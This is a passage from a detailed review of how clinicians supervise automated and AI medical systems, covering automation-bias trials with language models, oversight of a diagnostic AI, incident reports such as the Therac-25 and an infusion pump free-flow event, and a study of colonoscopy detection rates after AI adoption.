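If a physician first chooses 0.10, sees advice of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 20%. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician might therefore refuse an extreme dose and still move partway towards it. The physicians who moved most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have offered some protection.

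Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted an average of 962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations of how the system had reached its advice. Physicians did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

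The clinicians also did not look back at the patient, the monitor or the chart significantly more after unsafe advice. They probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without investigating why the system had produced it. That comparison is enough to reject one recommendation, but a supervisor who has to decide whether a pump is reacting to a faulty sensor or a bleeding patient needs to check the evidence again.

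The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, had decided to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead. Two is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the finding matters for wards where a nurse or doctor must overrule a machine that colleagues trust.

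### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Most research on clinicians working with AI concerns diagnosis, particularly from medical images. Many of these studies compare clinicians' average performance with and without the software. That average can rise even when clinicians fail to catch the software's errors. Suppose a clinician alone reads 85 of 100 scans correctly, while the software reads 95 correctly. If the clinician copies every answer from the software, they get ten more scans right but catch none of its five mistakes, including any they would have avoided alone.

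*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations and became less accurate. Explaining the advice has not reliably prevented this. Festor and colleagues summarise earlier imaging experiments in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. However, one study in the scoping review found that explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In other experiments in the review, some kinds of explanation made users trust the software too much or increased their mental workload.

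Experiments with language models have used written cases instead of images. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than they did. The trial did not test what would happen if the model was wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out a randomised trial to test this in Pakistan. The results appear in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations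 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the next steps without knowing which group each participant was in.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If these scores average all six cases, and the flawed-advice group did no worse on the three cases where its advice was sound, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

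The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Because no group worked without AI, part of the gap could reflect the benefit of right advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Harm seems the larger part, since good advice added little in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the two trials used different cases and presented the advice differently.

The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial shows only that 20 hours of teaching, including practice in evaluating AI output, did not remove the problem.

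In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three cases again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

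The result supports giving people case-specific warnings, although the trial did not separate their effect from the benchmark figure's. Such a warning also works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. For a blood-pressure pump, an arm-cuff reading would be a comparable safeguard because it does not depend on the arterial catheter.

The 2025 trial's results are still mostly relevant, even though newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the one it used, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and measured how the physicians performed.

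### Experienced physicians reviewing an AI's cases

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied oversight without planting any errors. Their system, Google's g-AMIE, interviewed patient actors by text but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician then edited both and decided whether to send the message.

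The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised other clinicians. They reviewed 60 scenarios, each handled by the AI and by two groups of human clinicians, without knowing who had done the interview. One group was made up of early-career primary care physicians, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The overseers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved the AI's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. When the overseers edited the early-career physicians' work, they improved it in about 12 scenarios.

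One explanation is that the AI left little to improve. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios according to an automated scoring system, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other human group. An overseer who changes a mostly correct draft has more chances to make it worse than to improve it. Bainbridge described this difficulty, in which the person checking the machine may be less accurate than the machine.

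But the overseers had aims besides correcting errors. They often shortened the AI's long notes, sometimes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and made some edits for billing or communication with other clinicians. The independent raters may have judged the notes with other purposes in mind. Vedadi and colleagues also read the edits and found that overseers consistently corrected details the AI had invented or recalled incorrectly. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that expert editing improves a good draft, but it provides no detection rate, which would require knowing how many errors each overseer should have found.

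Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in earlier research. Overseers still found it demanding, and some wanted to be able to contact the patient directly.

These physicians had an easier supervisory task in several respects than a nurse with a closed-loop pump. The case was finished, so the evidence didn't change while they read it. They had the transcript and the note on one screen, and nothing reached the patient until they approved it. If a physician was called away for 20 minutes, the patient waited 20 minutes longer for a message.

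The pump keeps treating the patient even if the nurse is called away for 20 minutes, so the nurse has to decide when to check it as well as how to interpret what they see. The pump's treatment may also mask a problem, for example by holding a bleeding patient's blood pressure at 130 mmHg. A wrong diagnosis in a note stays there for the next reader to find, whereas a rising infusion rate may look acceptable at each check, and the nurse sees the problem only by comparing readings over time. Once they recognise it, they may need to take over the dosing within minutes.

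Unlike the overseers, the nurse can also examine the patient, repeat a measurement, and see whether a change in treatment works.

Some services fall between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chat agent from the company Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or stop the conversation and take over. The doctor therefore has a deadline and a running process to supervise, but pausing a conversation is usually safer than pausing a norepinephrine infusion.

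### Novices and experts

In the intensive care simulation, experience made no significant difference to how often physicians stopped unsafe doses. Those with under five years in intensive care stopped 79%, and those with more stopped 83%. These figures do not quite average to the 83% reported for everyone, so it would be unwise to read much into the gap. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors. With those requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe doses and seniors 91%.

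The juniors' result therefore depends on having a senior doctor to ask. When the only senior doctor on a night shift is with another patient, the juniors' 79% is the more realistic figure. Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals might let junior clinicians use some tools only when senior advice is available.

Studies of other tasks do not settle whether novices or experts are more vulnerable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found signs that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI when it is right and are more likely to accept its errors uncritically. It treats the larger gains as a hypothesis because the studies defined experience differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have observed complacency in both expert and novice operators, in line with Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

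Expertise does not solve the problem because experts may not check. A consultant may need only seconds to recognise that a rising norepinephrine rate suggests bleeding, but must first look at the rate, and has learned from years with a reliable pump that checking rarely reveals anything.

Experts can also trust automation too little. Medical Economics describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a system's advice even after learning that the system is more accurate than people. The tendency is strongest in highly trained experts, including physicians. An expert who distrusts the device will catch more of its errors by rejecting more of its output, so a fair comparison with novices also has to count how often each group rejects correct output.

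### When errors are rare

All of these experiments deliberately made the automation wrong unusually often. A third of the doses in the intensive care simulation were unsafe, and half of the cases in the two trials with physicians trained in AI contained errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergencies, gave each participant 12 recommendations about blood transfusion or neurosurgery, three of them wrong. Its designers chose 75% accuracy partly because earlier studies had used it.

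Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a busy physician in an hour. But a hospital would not keep a pump that gave an unsafe dose one time in three, and how often a device makes errors affects how people respond to it.

Suppose physicians kept the sensitivity of 1.5 from the simulation but worked with a system that gave an unsafe recommendation only once in 100. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 recommendations. The last column assumes the physicians became more reluctant to intervene and stopped only 5% of the safe recommendations.

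| | As in the simulation | Errors rare, same threshold | Errors rare, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 333 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe ones stopped | 277 (83%) | 8 (83%) | 4 or 5 (45%) |
| Safe ones stopped | 193 | 287 | 50 |
| Share of all stops that were justified | 59% | 3% | 8% |

In the middle column, about 97 of every 100 interruptions would be unnecessary, and staff would probably not keep interrupting so often for long. If they raised their threshold for interrupting, they would miss more than half of the unsafe recommendations, even though neither their clinical knowledge nor the device had changed. No study has measured such a shift in clinicians who supervise a closed-loop device, but these illustrative figures show why the 83% cannot simply be applied to a ward.

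Earlier laboratory work supports this. In one experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The scoping review also found studies in which users' trust fell sharply after they saw a system fail, even when it was performing within its expected range. A physician who catches a dangerous dose in the second case of an experiment is likely to examine the next four more carefully, but a nurse whose pump has worked for 200 shifts has had no such warning.

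Short experiments also leave out the long quiet period. Sterz and colleagues include self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, among the conditions for effective oversight. This includes staying attentive, and they argue that oversight becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Nagendran and colleagues report that physicians in the simulation spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case, which is too short for boredom to set in. The results also show only whether physicians stopped a dose, not how long a running fault would have gone unnoticed.

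Waiting for natural failures would be impractical. If a pump went seriously wrong in one operation in 1,000, researchers would need to watch about 30,000 operations to see 30 failures, which would take 120,000 hours at four hours each. They could instead run the same simulated failure with clinicians who have used the pump for two years and with newly trained ones. This would take far less time, but the groups might differ in other ways, such as age or how often they had dosed by hand before the pumps arrived.

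Some errors might be easier to catch in real work than in the experiments, because a nurse sees the same patient for hours and colleagues and relatives may notice a change. The frequent errors in the experiments probably inflate detection rates, but nobody knows by how much, or how far the extra information on a ward offsets this.

The wider literature does not fill this gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis and 26 treatment decisions, with some counted in more than one category. About 86% reported favourable results, but usually on short-term measures such as accuracy, speed or acceptance. Only four of the 26 treatment studies defined success by patient outcomes.

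Even the research on trust relied heavily on self-reports. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used questionnaires or similar methods, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often people overrode the system. Only six checked whether trust matched the system's accuracy. A survey could show that nurses have a healthy scepticism about their pump, but not whether they check its infusion rate.

The studies paid still less attention to loss of awareness and skill fade, and did not systematically test for either by following clinicians over time. On loss of awareness, the review cites one qualitative study in intensive care, which suggested that more automation might make clinicians less able to detect and respond to errors.

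## Incident reports: cases in which supervision failed or succeeded

In the experiments, researchers planted the errors, and the clinicians knew they were in a study. Incident reports describe unplanned faults that arose during ordinary work. These reports cannot show how often supervisors fail, but the better ones record what the user saw and believed at the time, which helps to distinguish gaps in the user's knowledge from faults in the device.

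### The Therac-25 and the reading that was too low

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, with a target and a filter in the beam's path. A turntable moved these parts in and out. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient received an enormous dose. The machine relied largely on software to prevent this.

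On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a man's ninth treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then corrected it to "e" for electron and confirmed the other entries with a few quick key presses. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and did not register the correction she made during that time. One part of the software kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position, and the screen showed "beam ready".

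When the operator started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, and it stopped again with the same message. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. The radiation had probably overwhelmed the detectors, and the software did not warn operators when that happened.

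Almost everything the operator could see or had learned suggested a harmless interruption. A sheet on the machine listed Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2", a term the manual did not explain. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later testified that the message meant a dose either too high or too low. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instruction had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. In the Tyler control room that day, the video link was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

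A rule requiring operators to see and speak to the patient before pressing "P" could have prevented the second exposure, because the man was already getting off the table. It would not have prevented the first, which happened before the screen showed anything wrong. More practice at the keyboard would not have helped either, because the fault appeared only when someone edited quickly.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The intercom was now working, so she heard him moaning and went straight in without pressing "P". He also died, but this time the hospital found the cause. Its physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service, and the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54 and worked out that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained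 how fast to type. Hager and the operator succeeded because they stopped using the machine, reconstructed the sequence and persisted when the manufacturer could not find a fault.

Staff elsewhere were less likely to suspect the machine because AECL had misinformed them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch on the turntable. It redesigned the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. According to Leveson and Turner, the staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad. They did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of AECL's safety claim. The company also told them that no similar injuries had occurred.

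The staff at Yakima lacked information about the machine's past accidents more than they lacked skill. Leveson and Turner point to a US Air Force requirement that contractors give operators a continually updated record of a system's failures and the corrections made. They concede that this programme would be impractical for commercial products, but suggest that governments could require manufacturers to provide similar information. The FDA's list of what users should understand about a closed-loop device does not include its history of failures and corrections.

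### An infusion pump that ran while paused

The University of Wisconsin's hospital prepared its staff much better. Before introducing "smart" infusion pumps, which check doses against preset limits, it analysed how they might fail. Other hospitals had loaded the tubing incorrectly, so its compulsory training for anaesthesia staff emphasised that step. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event with Smart Intravenous Infusion Pump* (Schroeder, Wolman and colleagues, 2006) reports that someone still loaded the tubing incorrectly three weeks after the pumps arrived.

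The patient was a 58-year-old man having heart surgery, and the pump held nitroglycerin, which lowers blood pressure. A plastic flange on the tubing had gone into the pump from the front instead of from above. The pump door still latched, which released the clip that normally blocks the line. But the flange held the door slightly open, so the pump's moving fingers could not squeeze the tubing shut. When someone later opened the last clamp between the pump and the patient, the drug flowed freely even though the pump was paused.

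During set-up, the pump had sounded two alarms with the message "Fluid side occlusion", which suggests a blockage rather than uncontrolled flow. The alarms stopped when the clinician paused the pump. The gap was at the top of the door, where nobody could see it because the pump hung at eye level.

The man's blood pressure fell almost immediately. The team gave repeated injections of vasopressor, examined his heart with ultrasound and restored his pressure within minutes. They found only afterward that the nitroglycerin bottle was empty. He recovered without lasting harm. The team had supervised the patient successfully but had not caught the device's fault in time to stop the drug. With a larger bottle, the drug might have kept flowing while they treated its effects. A closed-loop vasopressor pump could also have masked the fall in pressure, as it can during a slow bleed.

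In TechNation, a trade magazine, Juuso Leinonen of the safety organisation ECRI explains that a pump cannot detect uncontrolled flow. Manufacturers regard the roller clamp, which a person closes by hand on the tubing, as the main protection against it. In the Wisconsin accident, staff had opened the clamp early so that they could start the drug immediately. Keeping it closed until they needed the drug would have prevented the accident, but would have added a step in an emergency.

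The other habit is to look at the drip chamber, where falling drops show that fluid is moving. *Ideas That Work*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, recommends doing this after setting up an infusion. But at Wisconsin, the clamp nearer the patient was still closed during set-up, so there was probably little or no flow. Staff would have had to look again when they opened that clamp.

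### A robot that stopped and a plan that moved

Supervision can also fail after the device has clearly signaled a fault. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot entered an unrecoverable error state. The surgeon chose to move the robot's camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The procedure became very long, the gas that held the operating space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

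Alemzadeh and colleagues list several causes, including inadequate training for such errors, the failed part, and possibly the surgeon's decision. Training could not have prevented the part's failure, but a rehearsed rule about when to abandon the robot might have shortened the operation. The same kind of rule would help a nurse whose closed-loop pump has entered its fallback mode.

A report submitted to the FDA during the COVID-19 pandemic describes an error involving radiotherapy-planning software that uses machine learning. Someone working from home on a small laptop screen accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. A reviewer later approved the plan without noticing the change, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. No harm was recorded. The report does not describe what the reviewer looked at. The reviewer might have found the error by comparing the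 target with the original scan, but it would have been much easier to see if the software had highlighted every change to a target.

### Counting device problems and use problems

The planning error is one of 266 reports about 25 machine-learning devices that reached the FDA's public database, known as MAUDE, between January 2015 and October 2021. They divide as follows:

| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm | Share with harm |
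|---|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 | 13% |
| How someone used it | 18 (7%) | 10 | 56% |

Use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). These figures are not a safe basis for concluding either that devices fail often or that users cause the harm.

One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly because of mechanical faults such as unexpected movement. Without it, use problems could make up as much as 22% of the remaining 82 reports. The high rate of harm may also come from the way people report. A broken part leaves something to report even when nobody is hurt, but a nurse who enters a wrong setting and corrects it may tell no one. If about 57 harmless use problems went unreported, while the figures for device problems were complete, the two rates of harm would be equal:

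*10 ÷ (18 + 57) ≈ 13%*

Not all the users were clinicians. Six of the 18 use problems involved a home heart monitor that could not detect heart attacks, and in five of them people received a "normal" rhythm reading while having one. Supervision succeeded in 11 near misses, in which users intercepted a potentially harmful problem, such as an excessive dose of insulin or radiation.

Surgical robots have a larger record of incidents. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over about 1.75 million operations. They read 410 injury reports individually and found that 62% involved a device malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. Of 86 deaths, the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes. Nearly a third of the death reports gave no usable cause.

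The robot data also suggest that faults are less likely to harm patients when they interrupt the operation. Of 536 reports of system errors, in which the robot detected a problem and required a reset or a stop, 24 (about 4%) involved injury or death, and teams changed to another surgical method in 62%. Of 1,111 reports of damaged instrument covers or electrical arcing, 17% involved injury, and teams seldom changed method. The comparison is imperfect because an arc can burn tissue before anyone has time to respond.

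*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) still treats the analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues as the most comprehensive. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 56% were hardware failures during surgery. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices and counts 489 events, all from 36 of those devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had listed user error as a potential risk for only 30 of the 691.

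Healthcare Brew (2025) describes research that found 182 recalls of 60 AI-enabled devices by November 2024. A recall shows that a product needed correction, but not whether a clinician noticed the problem first.

### What the reports leave out

Nobody knows how many times clinicians used the 25 machine-learning devices, so the 266 reports cannot yield a failure rate. Alemzadeh and colleagues could estimate one for surgical robots because the manufacturer published the number of operations. Even then, reported malfunctions came to 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own records averaged 3%.

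Under-reporting is an old problem. Leveson and Turner cite a US government finding that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At the time of the first Therac-25 accidents, only manufacturers and importers had to report. The law has covered hospitals since 1990, but manufacturers still submitted 241 of the 266 machine-learning reports. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in how a report explains an accident, and several attributed events to user error and said the device had worked as designed.

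Direct observation reveals many more errors than incident reports do. AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017) summarises a study in which observers watched nurses use these pumps in several hospitals. They found at least one error in 60% of infusions, although harm was rare and most such errors would never be reported as incidents.

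The reports that do exist can be mislabelled or incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found that many incidents reported as malfunctions of one home glucose meter were user errors, such as using expired test strips. *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events* (Amoore, 2014) analysed a database of 1,404 incidents and found that the cause could not be identified in more than 40% of those involving infusion devices.

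Incident reports seldom record what users had learned or when, which is their most serious gap as evidence about training. The Therac-25 account is unusually informative because it draws on sworn testimony, and the Wisconsin account because clinicians at the hospital wrote it. When a report cites "inadequate training", readers usually cannot tell whether the user had missed the course, forgotten it, or remembered it and still made the mistake.

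### Why more training is often the weakest response

The loading course at Wisconsin had just failed, so repeating it would have meant relying on the same measure. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that training "cannot be relied on to overcome design flaws in equipment", and the manufacturer later modified the pump and its error messages. For mistakes in programming pumps, ECRI similarly recommends automatic programming where possible, with the nurse still verifying the result, and training in manual entry where it is not.

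A course helps only the people who attend it, and they have to remember the lesson while busy. They may also have to weigh it against what the device displays. The Wisconsin clinician would have needed to suspect uncontrolled flow while the screen indicated a blockage. A pump that cannot close on badly loaded tubing protects everyone, including a temporary nurse on a first shift.

The Therac-20, the Therac-25's predecessor, contained the same software error, but independent circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist in Chicago noticed the machine blowing fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, because the students made many more odd editing mistakes than experienced staff did. AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25 that would stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

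Other incidents need different remedies. Three of the cases below come from Amoore, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes the lidocaine overdose. The last two columns are judgements based on those accounts.

| What happened | Would training have helped? | What else could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff were slow to shock a patient in cardiac arrest because the hospital had installed unfamiliar defibrillators without training them | Very probably | Introducing the new model only after training |
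| A nurse with little experience of a pump entered 41.7 mL an hour of lidocaine instead of 4.17, and the patient died | Possibly, as would a second person's check | Programming the pump directly from the prescription |
| A nurse stretched to silence an alarm and pressed a nearby button that added 10 mL an hour, giving a baby about 100 times the intended diamorphine | Probably not, because either button silenced the alarm | Moving the buttons apart, and placing the pump within easy reach |
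| Someone connected a blood-pressure cuff's air hose to a patient's vein because the connectors matched, and the patient died | Not reliably | Connectors that do not fit each other |

Training seems most useful when users lack a piece of knowledge and least useful when they know what to do but slip. A clinician's list of personal mistakes with syringe pumps, in APSF's *Mishaps Involving IV Infusion Pumps Concern Reader*, offers some support. The clinician marked the mistakes that become rarer with experience, which included failing to engage the plunger but not forgetting to connect the tubing to the patient. The list is one person's recollection, though it fits the cases in the table.

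Training still has advantages over redesign. A hospital can warn its staff the same afternoon, while a manufacturer may need months to change a pump. A redesign can also address the wrong cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and AECL's new switch would not have fixed that error. The redesign made the Yakima staff more confident in a machine that was still dangerous.

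Designers also cannot remove a fault that nobody has foreseen. Wisconsin's analysis was thorough but did not predict this fault, and no course could have described it in advance. The patient was safe because the team could treat a sudden fall in blood pressure before they knew its cause. They presumably owed that skill to years of practising anaesthesia rather than to the course on the pump.

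## Studies of skill after long use of automation

A hospital that gives work to a machine needs to know whether its staff keep the kind of skill that protected the Wisconsin patient. Finding out requires comparing their unaided performance with their own earlier results. Few researchers have made this comparison in medicine. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera.

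### Four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors found adenomas without the software once they had begun using it routinely.

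Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software, and any doctor who had not worked in both periods. The remaining 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

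The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

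Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The fall was uneven. The later counts below come from subtracting each centre's earlier figures from its totals.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, software off | Change in points |
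|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Centres 1 and 3 account for about four fifths of the lost detections. The decline was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the better centres fell further because they started higher, or because chance had raised their rates in the first period. Chance could explain why the best centres fell most, but it would not by itself lower the total unless someone had chosen these centres because their rates were high in that period. But because so few doctors contribute so much of the change,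 the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

### Fewer adenomas or worse searching

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

*detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × chance that the doctor finds at least one*

Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma. The detection rate of 28.4% would then mean that the doctors found an adenoma in 71% of those patients. If 40% of the later patients also had one, the later rate of 22.4% would mean that this share had fallen to 56%. But the detection rate would also fall to 22.4% if the share stayed at 71% and only 31.5% of the later patients had an adenoma.

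The measured differences between patients explain very little of the 6-point fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause the fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. Adjustment changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

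Unmeasured differences between the patients in the two periods are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, which freed appointments, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The researchers could not check this well because they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of the earlier cases and 40% of the later ones.

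The suspension also changed the doctors' work. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. However, those figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies and exclude the screening examinations that stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

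Evidence from Montreal also weakens tiredness as an explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at one hospital, found that unaided detection did not fall as the day went on. It was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, detection fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because doctors tired of the alerts. These comparisons were within a single day, so they do not rule out an effect of tiredness over a busy winter.

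### Why skill fade is a doubtful explanation

Skill fade is an unlikely explanation because the Polish doctors still did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the second period, 82% as many as in the first. They had also used AI very little relative to the length of their careers, in about 39 examinations each (734 in total), not counting the familiarisation period or any screening work. Osmani doubted that clinicians with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

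One possible change of habit is looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which people's eyes travelled less far across the colonoscopy image when the software was on. Doctors who come to rely on the software to direct their attention might keep looking this way when it is off. This would be closer to automation complacency than to lost competence. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen needs a reason to search them again rather than a course on what adenomas look like.

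The results with the software on also fit poorly with a loss of ability to recognise adenomas. In the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Added to the original 28.4%, that would give 36.5%, but the Polish doctors reached only 25.3% with AI. If they had only become worse at recognising adenomas, the software should have made up much of the difference, because it does the recognising.

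The software can't mark an adenoma that the camera never shows. Doctors who withdrew the camera faster, or who spent less time looking behind folds, would find fewer adenomas whether the software was on or off. So would doctors whose patients had fewer adenomas. Inspection times would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers had no data on them.

The software may have added little. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports an international randomised trial with experienced doctors that found no significant gain in adenoma detection. This result makes it less surprising that the detection rate with AI did not reach 36.5%, but it does not explain why that rate (25.3%) was lower than the rate the doctors had managed alone (28.4%). The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval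 0.63 to 1.02).

Across the second period, with and without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 331 of 1,382 patients (24.0%). Overall detection therefore fell after the centres introduced a tool meant to raise it. This decline fits better with a cause that affected both kinds of examination, such as a change in the patients or in how thoroughly doctors looked, than with a loss of skill that appears only when the software is off.

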